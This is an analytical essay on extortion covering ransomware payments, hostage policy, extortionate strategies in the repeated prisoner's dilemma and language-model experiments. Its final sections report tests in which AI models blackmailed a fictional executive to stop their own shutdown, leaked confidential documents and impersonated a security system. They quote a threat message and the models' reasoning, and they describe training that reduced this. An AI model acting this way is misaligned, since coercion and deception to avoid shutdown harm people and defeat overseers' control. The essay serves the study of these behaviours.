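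By early March there were signs that Change had paid $22 million. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that an affiliate was complaining online that BlackCat had kept all of it. The affiliate also said he still had the data Change had reportedly paid the gang to destroy. BlackCat then closed down, and its website displayed a fake notice saying that police had seized it. According to *Fake seizure notice appears on AlphV site* (2024), a source who had been involved with the gang said it had already been planning to return under another name.

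On 8 April a second gang, RansomHub, announced that it had the data and demanded another payment. It soon began leaking patients' records (Senator Cassidy's office, *Letter to CISA on Change Healthcare ransomware attack*, 2024). RansomHub also claimed to be selling the records, although an analyst quoted in IAPP's *Ransomware group sells medical, financial records from data breach* (2024) thought this was mainly an attempt to get more ransom money. SecurityWeek concluded that the cheated affiliate had taken the data to RansomHub, and that the large, fairly quick first payment had probably made the criminals think Change would pay again. The head of UnitedHealth, Change's parent company, told the Senate in May that paying had been his decision. The company later estimated that the attack had exposed data on about 190 million people.

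A gang that wants to collect from future targets has a reason to keep its promises to the present one, but only while the future business is worth more than the gain from cheating. Suppose BlackCat's operators were entitled to a fifth of each ransom. They kept the whole $22 million. Sharing it would have left them with $4.4 million, so sharing would have been more profitable only if it preserved future business worth more than the other $17.6 million. The FBI had already seized several of BlackCat's websites in December 2023, so its operators had little reason to expect a long future under that name.

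The affiliate had even less reason to protect BlackCat's reputation. He hadn't been paid, he worked under a pseudonym, and he could take the data to another gang. His second demand showed other companies that paying might not keep their data secret. That hurt extortionists in general, but he bore only a small part of the loss. Each gang that breaks its word reduces what targets will pay other gangs, just as each family that overpays raises what kidnappers demand from other families.

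### Promises that nobody can check

A ransomware gang that cares about its reputation has a reason to supply working decryption keys, because targets soon find out which gangs do. Reputation doesn't give it a reason to delete its copy of their files, since they can't check whether it has. Before 2024 many advisers recommended paying LockBit, then a leading gang, because they thought it had a strong financial interest in keeping its word. When police took over LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found that it had kept the data of targets that had paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes this as a basic flaw in the earlier advice. Coveware helps organisations respond to ransomware, so it sees many such cases first-hand.

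Later payments went wrong in other ways. In June 2026 a gang called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Somebody reportedly paid to have them deleted, but a different criminal group turned out to have samples of the data. That month the South African technology company MIP Holdings also paid a gang, The Gentlemen, to delete data, and the gang later began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to get ransoms from them too. In the autumn, somebody leaked the internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, which specialises in stealing files from law firms. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) notes that the chats identified several organisations that had paid to keep their cases secret. The gang may have fully intended to keep quiet.

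A blackmailer's target can buy silence with a stream of payments if only one person has the secret. But when several gangs and affiliates hold copies of the data, paying one gives the others no reason to stay quiet.

### Fewer targets pay

Many organisations seem to have learned this. A gang called CL0P has repeatedly found a flaw in a widely used program, stolen data from organisations that use it and tried to extort each of them. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many paid in each campaign.

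| Software attacked | Year | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | more than 100 | about 25% |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100 to 150 | close to 20% |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | about 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | several hundred | none that Coveware recorded |

The most informative campaign was the fifth, in 2025, against users of Oracle's business software. The Cleo data had not been very sensitive, and many MOVEit users could work out what CL0P had taken. Most Oracle users could not tell what had been taken, and their data was often very important, yet very few even replied to the gang. Coveware says this is because companies now know they will have to notify regulators and may face lawsuits whether or not they pay. The falling percentages exaggerate CL0P's decline in one respect, because at 2.5 per cent MOVEit would still have produced 50 to 75 payments,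 more than either of the earlier campaigns.

Refusals have also become more common in ransomware cases generally. In the cases that Coveware handles, the average annual share of targets that paid fell from 77 per cent to 24 per cent over seven years, according to Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review*. The share was 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and 20 per cent in the fourth, and it reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter, only 15 per cent of targets paid when the gang had stolen data without encrypting anything. Both rates rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80 per cent of cases still ended without a payment. The median payment that quarter was $400,000 and the average was just over $1 million.

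Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, also found a sharp fall in the share of victims who paid, from an estimated 78.9 per cent in 2022 to 62.8 per cent in 2024 and 28 per cent in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. But the gangs' total income hardly changed. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments for 2025 and expected the figure to reach $900 million as it identified more of them. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the figure for 2024 rose in the same way, from $813 million to $892 million. Gangs claimed 50 per cent more attacks in 2025, and the typical payment grew, which made up for the refusals.

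The downward trend is better established than any single percentage, because the percentages depend heavily on which attacks each source counts. Coveware's clients have hired a company that is sceptical of paying, while Chainalysis has to estimate how many attacks there were. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 technology managers whose organisations had been attacked, and found that 48 per cent of the organisations whose data was encrypted had paid. Some of the gap between this figure and the others must come from counting only cases of encryption, since an organisation that can't open its own files has more reason to pay than one that only fears embarrassment.

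### What is good for one target and bad for the rest

In 2023 hackers attacked two American casino companies, Caesars and MGM, within days of each other. Caesars reportedly paid $15 million, while MGM refused to pay and lost an estimated $100 million during ten days of disruption. Veeam reports that executives facing a ransom demand bring up this comparison years later. Two companies are a poor basis for a rule, and their losses may have differed for other reasons, but an executive who reasons this way isn't being foolish, because the harm from a payment falls mostly on other people.

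Suppose a gang spends $30,000 on each attack and demands $200,000, and a target that refuses loses $500,000. Each target saves $300,000 by paying. The gang breaks even if 15 per cent of targets pay. If 20 in every 100 pay, it makes a profit and keeps attacking, and the other 80 lose $40 million between them. If six of the 20 refused, the attacks would no longer be worth mounting. But none of the six would gain by refusing alone, and by the time a target has to decide, the attack on it has already happened.

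Governments face a similar temptation when terrorists take hostages. Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler analysed it in *To Bargain or Not to Bargain* (1988). A government would like terrorists to believe its promise never to give in, so that they don't take hostages. But once they have hostages, giving in may be the lesser evil, and terrorists who foresee this won't believe the promise.

Suppose terrorists gain 10 if the government concedes and lose 2 if it refuses. They will take hostages if they think the chance of a concession is better than one in six. The government loses 5 if it concedes. If it refuses, it loses 3 in an ordinary case, but 20 if the hostages are children or famous people, which happens 30 per cent of the time. A government that decides case by case will concede in those 30 per cent of cases, so the terrorists keep taking hostages and the government loses 3.6 each time on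 average. If the government could bind itself never to concede, and the terrorists believed it, they would take no hostages and the government would lose nothing.

If the terrorists don't believe the pledge, however, a government bound by it loses 8.1 each time, more than twice as much as one that gives way in the worst cases. It loses just as much if they believe the pledge but don't mind a refusal, perhaps because a murdered hostage brings them publicity. Lapan and Sandler therefore concluded that never negotiating works only under demanding conditions, including that the pledge is wholly credible and that the terrorists gain nothing from a failed attempt.

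### Governments that refuse concessions

The United States and Britain have long refused to pay terrorists for hostages, while several other European governments have reportedly paid. RUSI's *Kidnap for Ransom* discusses a bill Britain introduced in 2014 to stop its insurers from covering private ransom payments to terrorists, though their policies already excluded unlawful payments.

Using data on kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Sandler estimated in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016) that terrorists' successes in negotiations led to between 64 and 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. However, Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman studied 1,185 Western hostages in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) and found no evidence that refusing to pay had made Americans or Britons less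 likely to be kidnapped. They also found that jihadist groups had freed 81 per cent of their hostages from the European Union but only 25 per cent of the Americans.

Both findings could be true. Kidnappers often seize whichever foreigners they can reach and learn their nationality afterwards. When they do, a French payment encourages the kidnapping of Americans, and an American refusal protects travellers from every country equally, though it puts only American hostages at greater risk. Some jihadist groups also had political reasons to kill Americans, unrelated to ransom, which weakens the comparison of survival rates.

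A 1991 Italian law required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person's relatives so that they could not pay a ransom, although a judge could allow a payment as part of an investigation. Some prosecutors had been freezing assets on their own initiative since the 1970s. A freeze is more binding than a promise not to pay, because relatives without access to their money cannot pay even if they change their minds.

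Kidnapping for ransom almost disappeared from Italy, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to the law. The number of kidnappings peaked at about 75 in 1977 and was already far lower by 1991. Longer sentences and better policing probably helped, and drug trafficking offered criminal groups an easier way to make money. Families could also still pay by borrowing from friends or hiding the kidnapping from the police, and when they hid it, the police lost the chance to catch the kidnappers.

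### The planned British ban

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. The ban isn't yet law. The government intends to include it in its National Security Bill and to give more details in a cyber security plan later in December. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the announcement gave no timetable and did not explain how the government would enforce the ban. The idea went to public consultation in January 2025, and nearly three quarters of respondents supported it.

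Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* reports that organisations breaking the ban could face fines or other sanctions. The rules should also cover threats to publish stolen data when the target's computers still work. The government considers a wider ban disproportionate, so private companies outside critical infrastructure could still pay. Medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours and disclose any payment. The government calls the ban the first of its kind. North Carolina and Florida adopted bans for their own public bodies in 2021 and 2022, but neither covers private infrastructure companies as the UK's would.

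The ban rests on the assumption that gangs choose targets that are likely to pay. Zorz (2026), in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, reports that participants at a workshop held by the defence think tank RUSI objected that most attackers break in wherever they can. British organisations are also a small share of their targets. In the earlier example, suppose the ban covers two targets in every 100, which used to pay as often as the rest. The share that pays falls from 20 to 19.6 per cent, and the gang carries on as before. The organisations covered by the ban then suffer the same number of attacks and lose the option of paying.

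If gangs do choose carefully, the ban should protect public bodies. But James Neilson, an executive at the security company OPSWAT, expects the gangs to turn to organisations that the ban doesn't cover. He also points out that many public bodies already had policies against paying, which leaves less for the ban to change. Jen Ellis, a member of an international group of experts called the Ransomware Task Force, doubts that a ban would stop the attacks unless it were much broader. She does think it could push organisations to prepare better. That may be its most useful effect, since a hospital that can restore its systems from backups has less reason to pay.

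A more basic objection is that some organisations can't cope without paying. Neilson warns that the ban will either make criminals of desperate victims or leave those who obey it with long and costly disruption. A fine may not stop victims from paying. If paying saves a target $300,000 and the fine is $100,000, the target will still be tempted to pay and will have a new reason to keep quiet about it, like the Italian families. A much heavier penalty would be a stronger commitment, but it would fall on hospitals when patients most needed them. A government might not enforce it then, which is the problem that Lapan and Sandler described, and gangs may well test whether it would.

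Insurers imposed some discipline on kidnapping, but their methods may not transfer easily to ransomware. Shortland's *Insurance as Crime Governance* reports that participants in a workshop comparing the two crimes thought the kidnap negotiators' methods could not simply be copied. Cyber insurers compete in a large and growing market without shared rules like those at Lloyd's. At first they paid small ransoms without much argument to get their clients working again, which gave gangs little reason to keep their demands small.

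### Extortionists' use of AI

Criminals have begun to use AI for extortion, though it is unclear how much of the recent growth in attacks this explains. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model in a campaign of data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. The criminal used the model to examine stolen financial records, suggest how much to demand and draft the ransom notes. In July 2026 researchers identified a campaign called JadePuffer, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as probably the first ransomware attack run entirely by AI.

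A gang that can quickly read a target's accounts can better judge what the target can afford, so it should be less likely to ask for too much. Cheaper attacks could also undo some of the progress made by refusals. If AI cut the cost of the attack in the earlier example from $30,000 to $6,000, the gang would break even if 3 per cent of its targets paid, instead of 15 per cent.

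## Extortion strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threatener and the target meet in every round, so carrying out a threat can change what the same target does next, whereas a ransomware gang that publishes stolen files can influence only its later targets. The players never speak, so the threat consists entirely of how one responds to the other's moves.

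Suppose Alice and Bob now play a game without the button. In each round, they choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own scores both defect and get 1 each. Over many rounds, they can do better, because each can make future cooperation depend on how the other behaves.

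### How one player can fix the split

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that Alice can use this dependence to force an unequal split. She needs to remember only the last round. If each player's surplus is the amount by which their average score exceeds 1, Alice can make her surplus a fixed multiple of Bob's, however he plays. For a multiple of 3, she cooperates with these probabilities:

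| Last round | Alice's surplus minus three times Bob's | Chance that Alice cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only Alice cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

To set her chance of cooperating, Alice takes her own last move (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection) and adds one twenty-sixth of the middle column. Any divisor that is at least 13 would work. Press and Dyson proved the result with determinants, which is why these are called zero-determinant strategies. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give a simpler proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. The middle column is 26 times the expected change in Alice's cooperation from one round to the next. Her chance of cooperating stays between 0 and 1, so over a long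 game these changes must average out to zero. The middle column therefore also averages zero, so Alice's surplus is three times Bob's, and Bob gains nothing from a longer memory.

If Bob always cooperates, Alice cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. She scores about 3.73 on average and he scores 1.91, so their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91. Together they score 5.64, less than the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation. Alice can take points from Bob only by defecting while he cooperates, which raises her score by 2 and lowers his by 3, so some value is lost even though Bob has given in completely.

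If Alice sets a multiple of *k* and Bob always cooperates, she averages (2 + 13*k*)/(2 + 3*k*) and he averages (12 + 3*k*)/(2 + 3*k*). A multiple of 10 gives her 4.13 and him 1.31, and the total falls to 5.44. As she raises the multiple, Bob's gain from cooperating shrinks towards zero, but she can't average more than 4.33.

A multiple of 1 is fair. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is one of the strategies that produce it. It had won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in 1980, and many people took this as evidence that the most successful strategies are fair. The writer William Poundstone recounts this in Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of their result. Game theorists already knew, however, that a repeated game can have very unequal equilibria. *Human players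 manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* describes the new part of Press and Dyson's result as a class of strategies that never score less than the opponent and may score more.

### In what sense this is a threat

Bob can cooperate and average 1.91, or refuse and average 1. Whether this is extortion depends on what the two would otherwise have done. If they would have cooperated and scored 3 each, both of Bob's options leave him worse off, and Alice gains if he gives in and loses if he refuses. If they would have defected, Alice is offering him a lopsided trade that still leaves him better off.

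Alice carries out the threat a little at a time. Suppose Bob has been cooperating and defects once while Alice cooperates. He gains 2 points immediately, but the chance that she cooperates in the next round falls from 85 to 50 per cent. Once she defects, she tends to continue, because after a round in which she defects and Bob cooperates, she cooperates only 27 per cent of the time. Even if Bob goes straight back to cooperating, he can expect to lose about 2.45 points over the following rounds, which leaves him 0.45 points worse off overall. Alice loses three times as much, 1.36 points. If Bob keeps defecting, both players end up defecting, and Alice will never be the first to stop. Bob then has to cooperate for an average of 3.7 rounds, scoring nothing, before she cooperates again.

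This example is another reason not to rely on the ratio of harms in Baumann's heuristics. If Bob refuses completely, Alice loses 2.73 a round and Bob loses 0.91, so the ratio is one third and the threat should be infeasible. But Bob's best reply is still to give in if Alice won't change her strategy.

Alice's threat to defect is easier to believe than a threat to press the button, because defecting never lowers her score in the round itself, and if Bob will never cooperate, she can do no better. Her insistence on a multiple of 3 is less believable, because if Bob would accept a fairer split, she would score more by offering it than by continuing to score 1. Bob also has an assurance problem because, as Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund point out, a threatener is tempted to defect every time once the target cooperates unconditionally.

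Press and Dyson imagine that Alice sets her strategy running and goes to lunch. She can no longer change it in response to Bob's resistance, so resisting only loses him points. In Press and Dyson's simulations, a target who made small changes to raise his own score always ended up cooperating fully. But if Alice stays, Bob may refuse her demand in the hope that she will lower it. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Bob might even refuse in order to appear tough, as a weak target does in Sechser's model.

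### Extortionists who meet their own kind

If Bob uses the same strategy as Alice, each player's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Eventually both players defect in the same round, and after that neither ever cooperates again.

This makes it hard for extortion to spread in a population where successful strategies multiply. A rival strategy called win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and switches after scoring 0 or 1. Alice's strategy beats it by 2.36 to 1.45. But two players who use win-stay, lose-shift score 3 each, while two extortionists score 1 each. The extortionists therefore do worse on average, whatever the mix of the two types, and die out.

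Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, found the same pattern with a related strategy that fixes the opponent's score at 2. It beat win-stay, lose-shift in every match, but its share fell when the two competed in simulated populations of 1,024 players. However, they found that the coercive strategy can drive out players who always defect if the coercive players can recognise one another by a tag, cooperate among themselves, and start as more than a fifth of the population. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be brief, since others can evolve to copy the tag or otherwise defeat the recognition.

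In Stewart and Plotkin's *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), simulated populations that began with extortionate strategies moved to generous ones. Like an extortioner, a generous player enforces a fixed relation between the scores, but she takes the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. She never outscores her opponent, but she does well because generous players each score 3 when they play each other. Extortion lasted only in very small populations, where lowering a rival's score helps a player almost as much as raising her own. In Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, extortion lost this advantage once the population had more than about ten members.

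Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also found that extortion could help cooperation get started. Extortionists do as well as anyone in a population of constant defectors, so they can spread there by chance, and cooperative strategies can then replace them.

Extortion is much more successful between two separate populations than within one, because extortionists then never play each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated hosts and the microbes living inside them. When the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first by adjusting to their hosts, but over the long run the hosts evolved extortionate strategies and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. The slower-evolving hosts won because they held to their strategies while the microbes adapted.

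### Targets that hold out

A target can reverse this by fixing his own strategy and leaving the threatener to adapt. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) looked for "unbending" strategies, against which a threatener gets his highest score by offering an equal split. These include generous strategies.

Suppose Bob fixes a generous strategy that makes his score fall short of 3 by three times as much as Alice's does. If she sets her multiple at 3, the only scores that satisfy both relations are 2.5 for her and 1.5 for him. With a multiple of 2, she gets 2.6 and he gets 1.8. As she lowers the multiple towards 1, both scores approach 3. Against this strategy, demanding a larger multiple lowers her own score, so if she keeps adjusting to raise it, she will end up treating him fairly.

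But if Alice has fixed her multiple at 3 and won't adapt, Bob gets 1.5 instead of the 1.91 he would get by cooperating fully. Press and Dyson assume that the target adapts, while Chen and Fu assume that the threatener does. If neither adapts, both lose. In the ordinary game, neither player can prove that their strategy is fixed, though agents that can read each other's code might be able to.

In the online discussion, Press suggests how two players who both understand the theory could cooperate. Alice can choose a strategy that fixes Bob's average score anywhere between 1 and 3, whatever he does, and Bob can do the same to her. They could agree to give each other 3, and to lower the other's score for a time after any breach. Neither could then gain by secretly defecting. But the incentives to keep the agreement are rather weak. Bob alone determines Alice's score, so her only reason to give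 him 3 is how he might respond if she didn't.

### People against extortionate programs

People often refuse to give in even when their resistance cannot work. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds for money against one of four computer programs. Each point was worth ten cents, so mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 per round. The researchers didn't tell the students that they were playing a program or how long the game would last.

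| Program | Students | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (multiple of 3) | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion (multiple of 1.5) | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 |

Both extortionate programs earned more than the students who played them, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs. The strong extortion program would have earned about €0.37 a round from students who always cooperated, but students cooperated with the extortionate programs only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 playing generous programs.

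Against strong extortion, cooperating 10 per cent less often cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski regard this as costly punishment. The generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating, so the students' refusal probably wasn't just a failure to work out that cooperation would pay. More than half of the students also said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

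I am less sure that the human players meant to punish anyone. They cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the program cooperated and 22 per cent after it defected. Anyone who habitually returns like for like would cooperate less with a program that defects more, even if they hadn't noticed that it was extorting them.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students and the two strong programs. They varied whether the students knew they were playing a computer, and whether the game lasted 60 or 500 rounds. When students knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds, they cooperated with the extortionate program 68 per cent of the time and with the generous one 65 per cent. In those games, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. In the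 last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than it would have scored from mutual cooperation.

Neither change was enough by itself. Students who didn't know they were playing a computer kept resisting for 500 rounds, and generosity still earned more than extortion. When students knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs scored about the same. Knowing may matter because people don't resent unfairness from a computer, or because they see little point in trying to discipline one. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a person who never changed strategy.

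Human threateners can be stubborn too if they have an outside reason to win. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had students play one another for 49 rounds. In some games, a player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10 per cent more than the partner. Some students played generously and none seemed to extort when there was no bonus, but 19 players behaved much like extortionists when there was. Their partners often defected in protest, but the extortionists didn't become more cooperative. They earned less from the game itself than the generous players did, so extortion was worthwhile only because of the bonus.

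Unequal power can make extortion profitable without a prize. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group could have a partner replaced, so a partner who refused extortion risked replacement as well as repeated mutual defection. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 turned to extortion. They averaged 27.1 cents, while the other 16 averaged 22.1 cents. The extortionists' partners averaged 16.1 cents.

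### Language models and learning agents

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five small language models play 30-round games against the four programs from the 2014 experiment. Two were ordinary instruction-following models, and three were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The instruction-following models cooperated about equally with extortionate and generous programs. One of them, Llama, was 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the program had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

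On average, the reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points less with extortionate programs than with generous ones, and their games against extortionate programs mostly ended near mutual defection. This resembles the students' resistance but may have a different cause. In its written reasoning, the model Qwen3-8B often calculated the expected score for a single round and concluded that it should defect, which would be correct if the game lasted one round but is wrong in a game of thirty.

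Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. Qwen's cooperation with the generous programs rose and stayed high. Its cooperation with the extortionate programs still collapsed quickly, even though cooperating would have raised its total there too. All five models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how those would respond.

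A language model can also learn to exploit its opponent. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. When both copies were trained in the ordinary way, they learned to defect and scored 1 each per round. The researchers then gave one copy a record of earlier games and updated it only after every five games, while still updating the other after each game. The slower learner ended up scoring 3.96 a round and the faster one 0.1. The faster learner did worse than a target of Press and Dyson's extortion, which never pushes a fully cooperative target below 1. It could have guaranteed itself at least 1 a round by always defecting, but its training led it away from that strategy.

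In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents trained against simpler learners also developed strategies that closely matched Press and Dyson's extortionate ones, without being programmed to. When these agents played each other, they moved towards cooperation, whereas two players with fixed extortionate strategies end up defecting forever.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied how extortion can lead to cooperation. They first trained an agent against many different fixed strategies, until it could work out its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. They then stopped training this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, because an opponent that adapts will cooperate if cooperating raises its own score. They then trained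 two extortionate agents against each other. Both could still adapt during a game, so each agent's extortion made the other more cooperative, and further training increased their cooperation.

Agents that trained from the start against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners also came to cooperate. They ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner, or if Weis and colleagues told them at the start of each game whom they were facing. With that information, they no longer needed to learn about the opponent as they played. That learning had made them vulnerable to extortion, which in turn had led them to cooperate.

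## Language models that make threats in experiments

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can threaten only through its pattern of moves. Language models have also made threats in words, with a demand and a deadline, in tests where a model could blackmail an executive and in a simulated nuclear crisis where two models led rival states.

### The executive and the 5 p.m. shutdown

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 language models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model worked for a fictional company, where it could read the company's email and send messages without approval. In the best-known test, the model learned from the emails that the company planned to wipe it at 5 p.m. that day, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive behind the decision, was having an affair.

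In one run, Claude told Johnson that Rachel Johnson, the board and others would receive detailed evidence of the affair if he went ahead. VentureBeat quotes the end of the message: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." The message contains the demand, deadline and assurance that Schelling thought a compellent threat needs.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. According to The Decoder, these rates come from a text-only version of the test. Some models wrote out their reasoning before acting. GPT-4.5 wrote that using the affair was "the best strategic move at this stage", and Grok 3 Beta wrote that it was risky and unethical but perhaps the most effective way to get a delay.

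The rates count only threats, so they don't show what a model would have done if Johnson had refused. Punishment could hardly have deterred the model from sending the evidence, because the company was about to delete the model anyway. But it had little reason to send the evidence. It could send nothing after the wipe, and sending the evidence earlier would have given up its only hold over Johnson, as a kidnapper does by killing the hostage. Exposing the affair could have helped the model only if the scandal delayed the shutdown. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed Johnson's wife without making a threat first, posing as an automated security system and falsely claiming that company policy required it to report misconduct.

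### What raised and lowered the blackmail rate

In one variation, the emails said that a newer model with the same goals would take over, so the shutdown would not have set back the model's goals. Some models still blackmailed the executive. In a related test set at a military contractor, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goals, but nobody planned to shut the model down. All 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs.

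When the researchers explicitly told models not to use anyone's personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96 per cent but was still 37 per cent. Giving models another way to object may work better. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an experiment with ten models in which a channel for raising concerns, run by an outside party, cut the blackmail rate from 38.73 to 1.21 per cent. The two experiments started from very different rates, so they do not provide a fair comparison of the methods. Still, the second result suggests that much of the blackmail occurred because the models lacked another way to object.

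Anthropic had deliberately removed most of the models' other options. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quotes the researchers as saying they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer other ways out. They had also tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's own models and left out safeguards such as a person or program checking outgoing messages. They had not seen this behaviour in real use. The 96 per cent figure therefore measures how often a model blackmails when it has a secret to exploit and almost no other options, which is very different from the chance that an office assistant will blackmail its boss.

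The models may also have noticed that the situation was artificial. When the researchers asked Claude to assess whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. This suggests that tests could understate the danger. But the researchers did not assign these conclusions at random, and Claude may have been more likely to conclude that the scenario was real in runs where it was already heading towards blackmail for other reasons.

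In a later experiment, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the rate rose when Anthropic's researchers strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with desperation, and fell when they strengthened one associated with calm. Selten's kidnapper also becomes more dangerous when provoked, but provocation affects whether he carries out a threat, whereas these patterns affected whether the model made one.

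### Where the blackmail may have come from

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict human text. Its developer then trains it to behave as an assistant. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated which stage gave Anthropic's models the tendency to blackmail. The later training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or it might have left a gap that the models filled with what they had learned in pretraining. The researchers think the gap was largely responsible.

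When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety examples were conversations in which the model had no tools. A scenario in which an AI has access to email, will soon be shut down and knows an executive's secret looked more like the opening of a thriller than like those conversations. On this account, the model continued the story as an AI in science fiction might.

Several results fit this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, perhaps because its safety training had linked good behaviour to the character of Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. When Kutasov and colleagues ran a smaller version of Anthropic's safety training on a small model, misbehaviour fell slightly and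 then levelled off. If the training had accidentally rewarded misbehaviour, it should have increased.

This does not prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good stories could improve a model's behaviour whatever had made it bad. But if science fiction was the cause, the models' written reasoning is a poor guide to why they made the threat, because they would be imitating a villain's cold calculation as well as his threat. The ratios of gain to loss that explain when a person would find extortion worthwhile may then explain little about these threats.

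### Training the threats away

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations much like those in the tests. This helped surprisingly little. The training worked much better when the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values.

| Added training | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of turning down similar temptations | Average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
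| Similar examples that included ethical reasoning | Average of three tests | 22% | about 3% |
| Advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas | Average of three tests | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's intended character, and stories about well-behaved AIs | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The average covers blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, so the first three rows don't give the rate for blackmail alone. The advice examples were the most efficient. In them, the user, rather than the model, faced the temptation to reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and the model only had to give good advice. Even so, a set of these examples worked as well as a set of ethical reasoning examples 28 times its size. The quality of the examples also mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each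 answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

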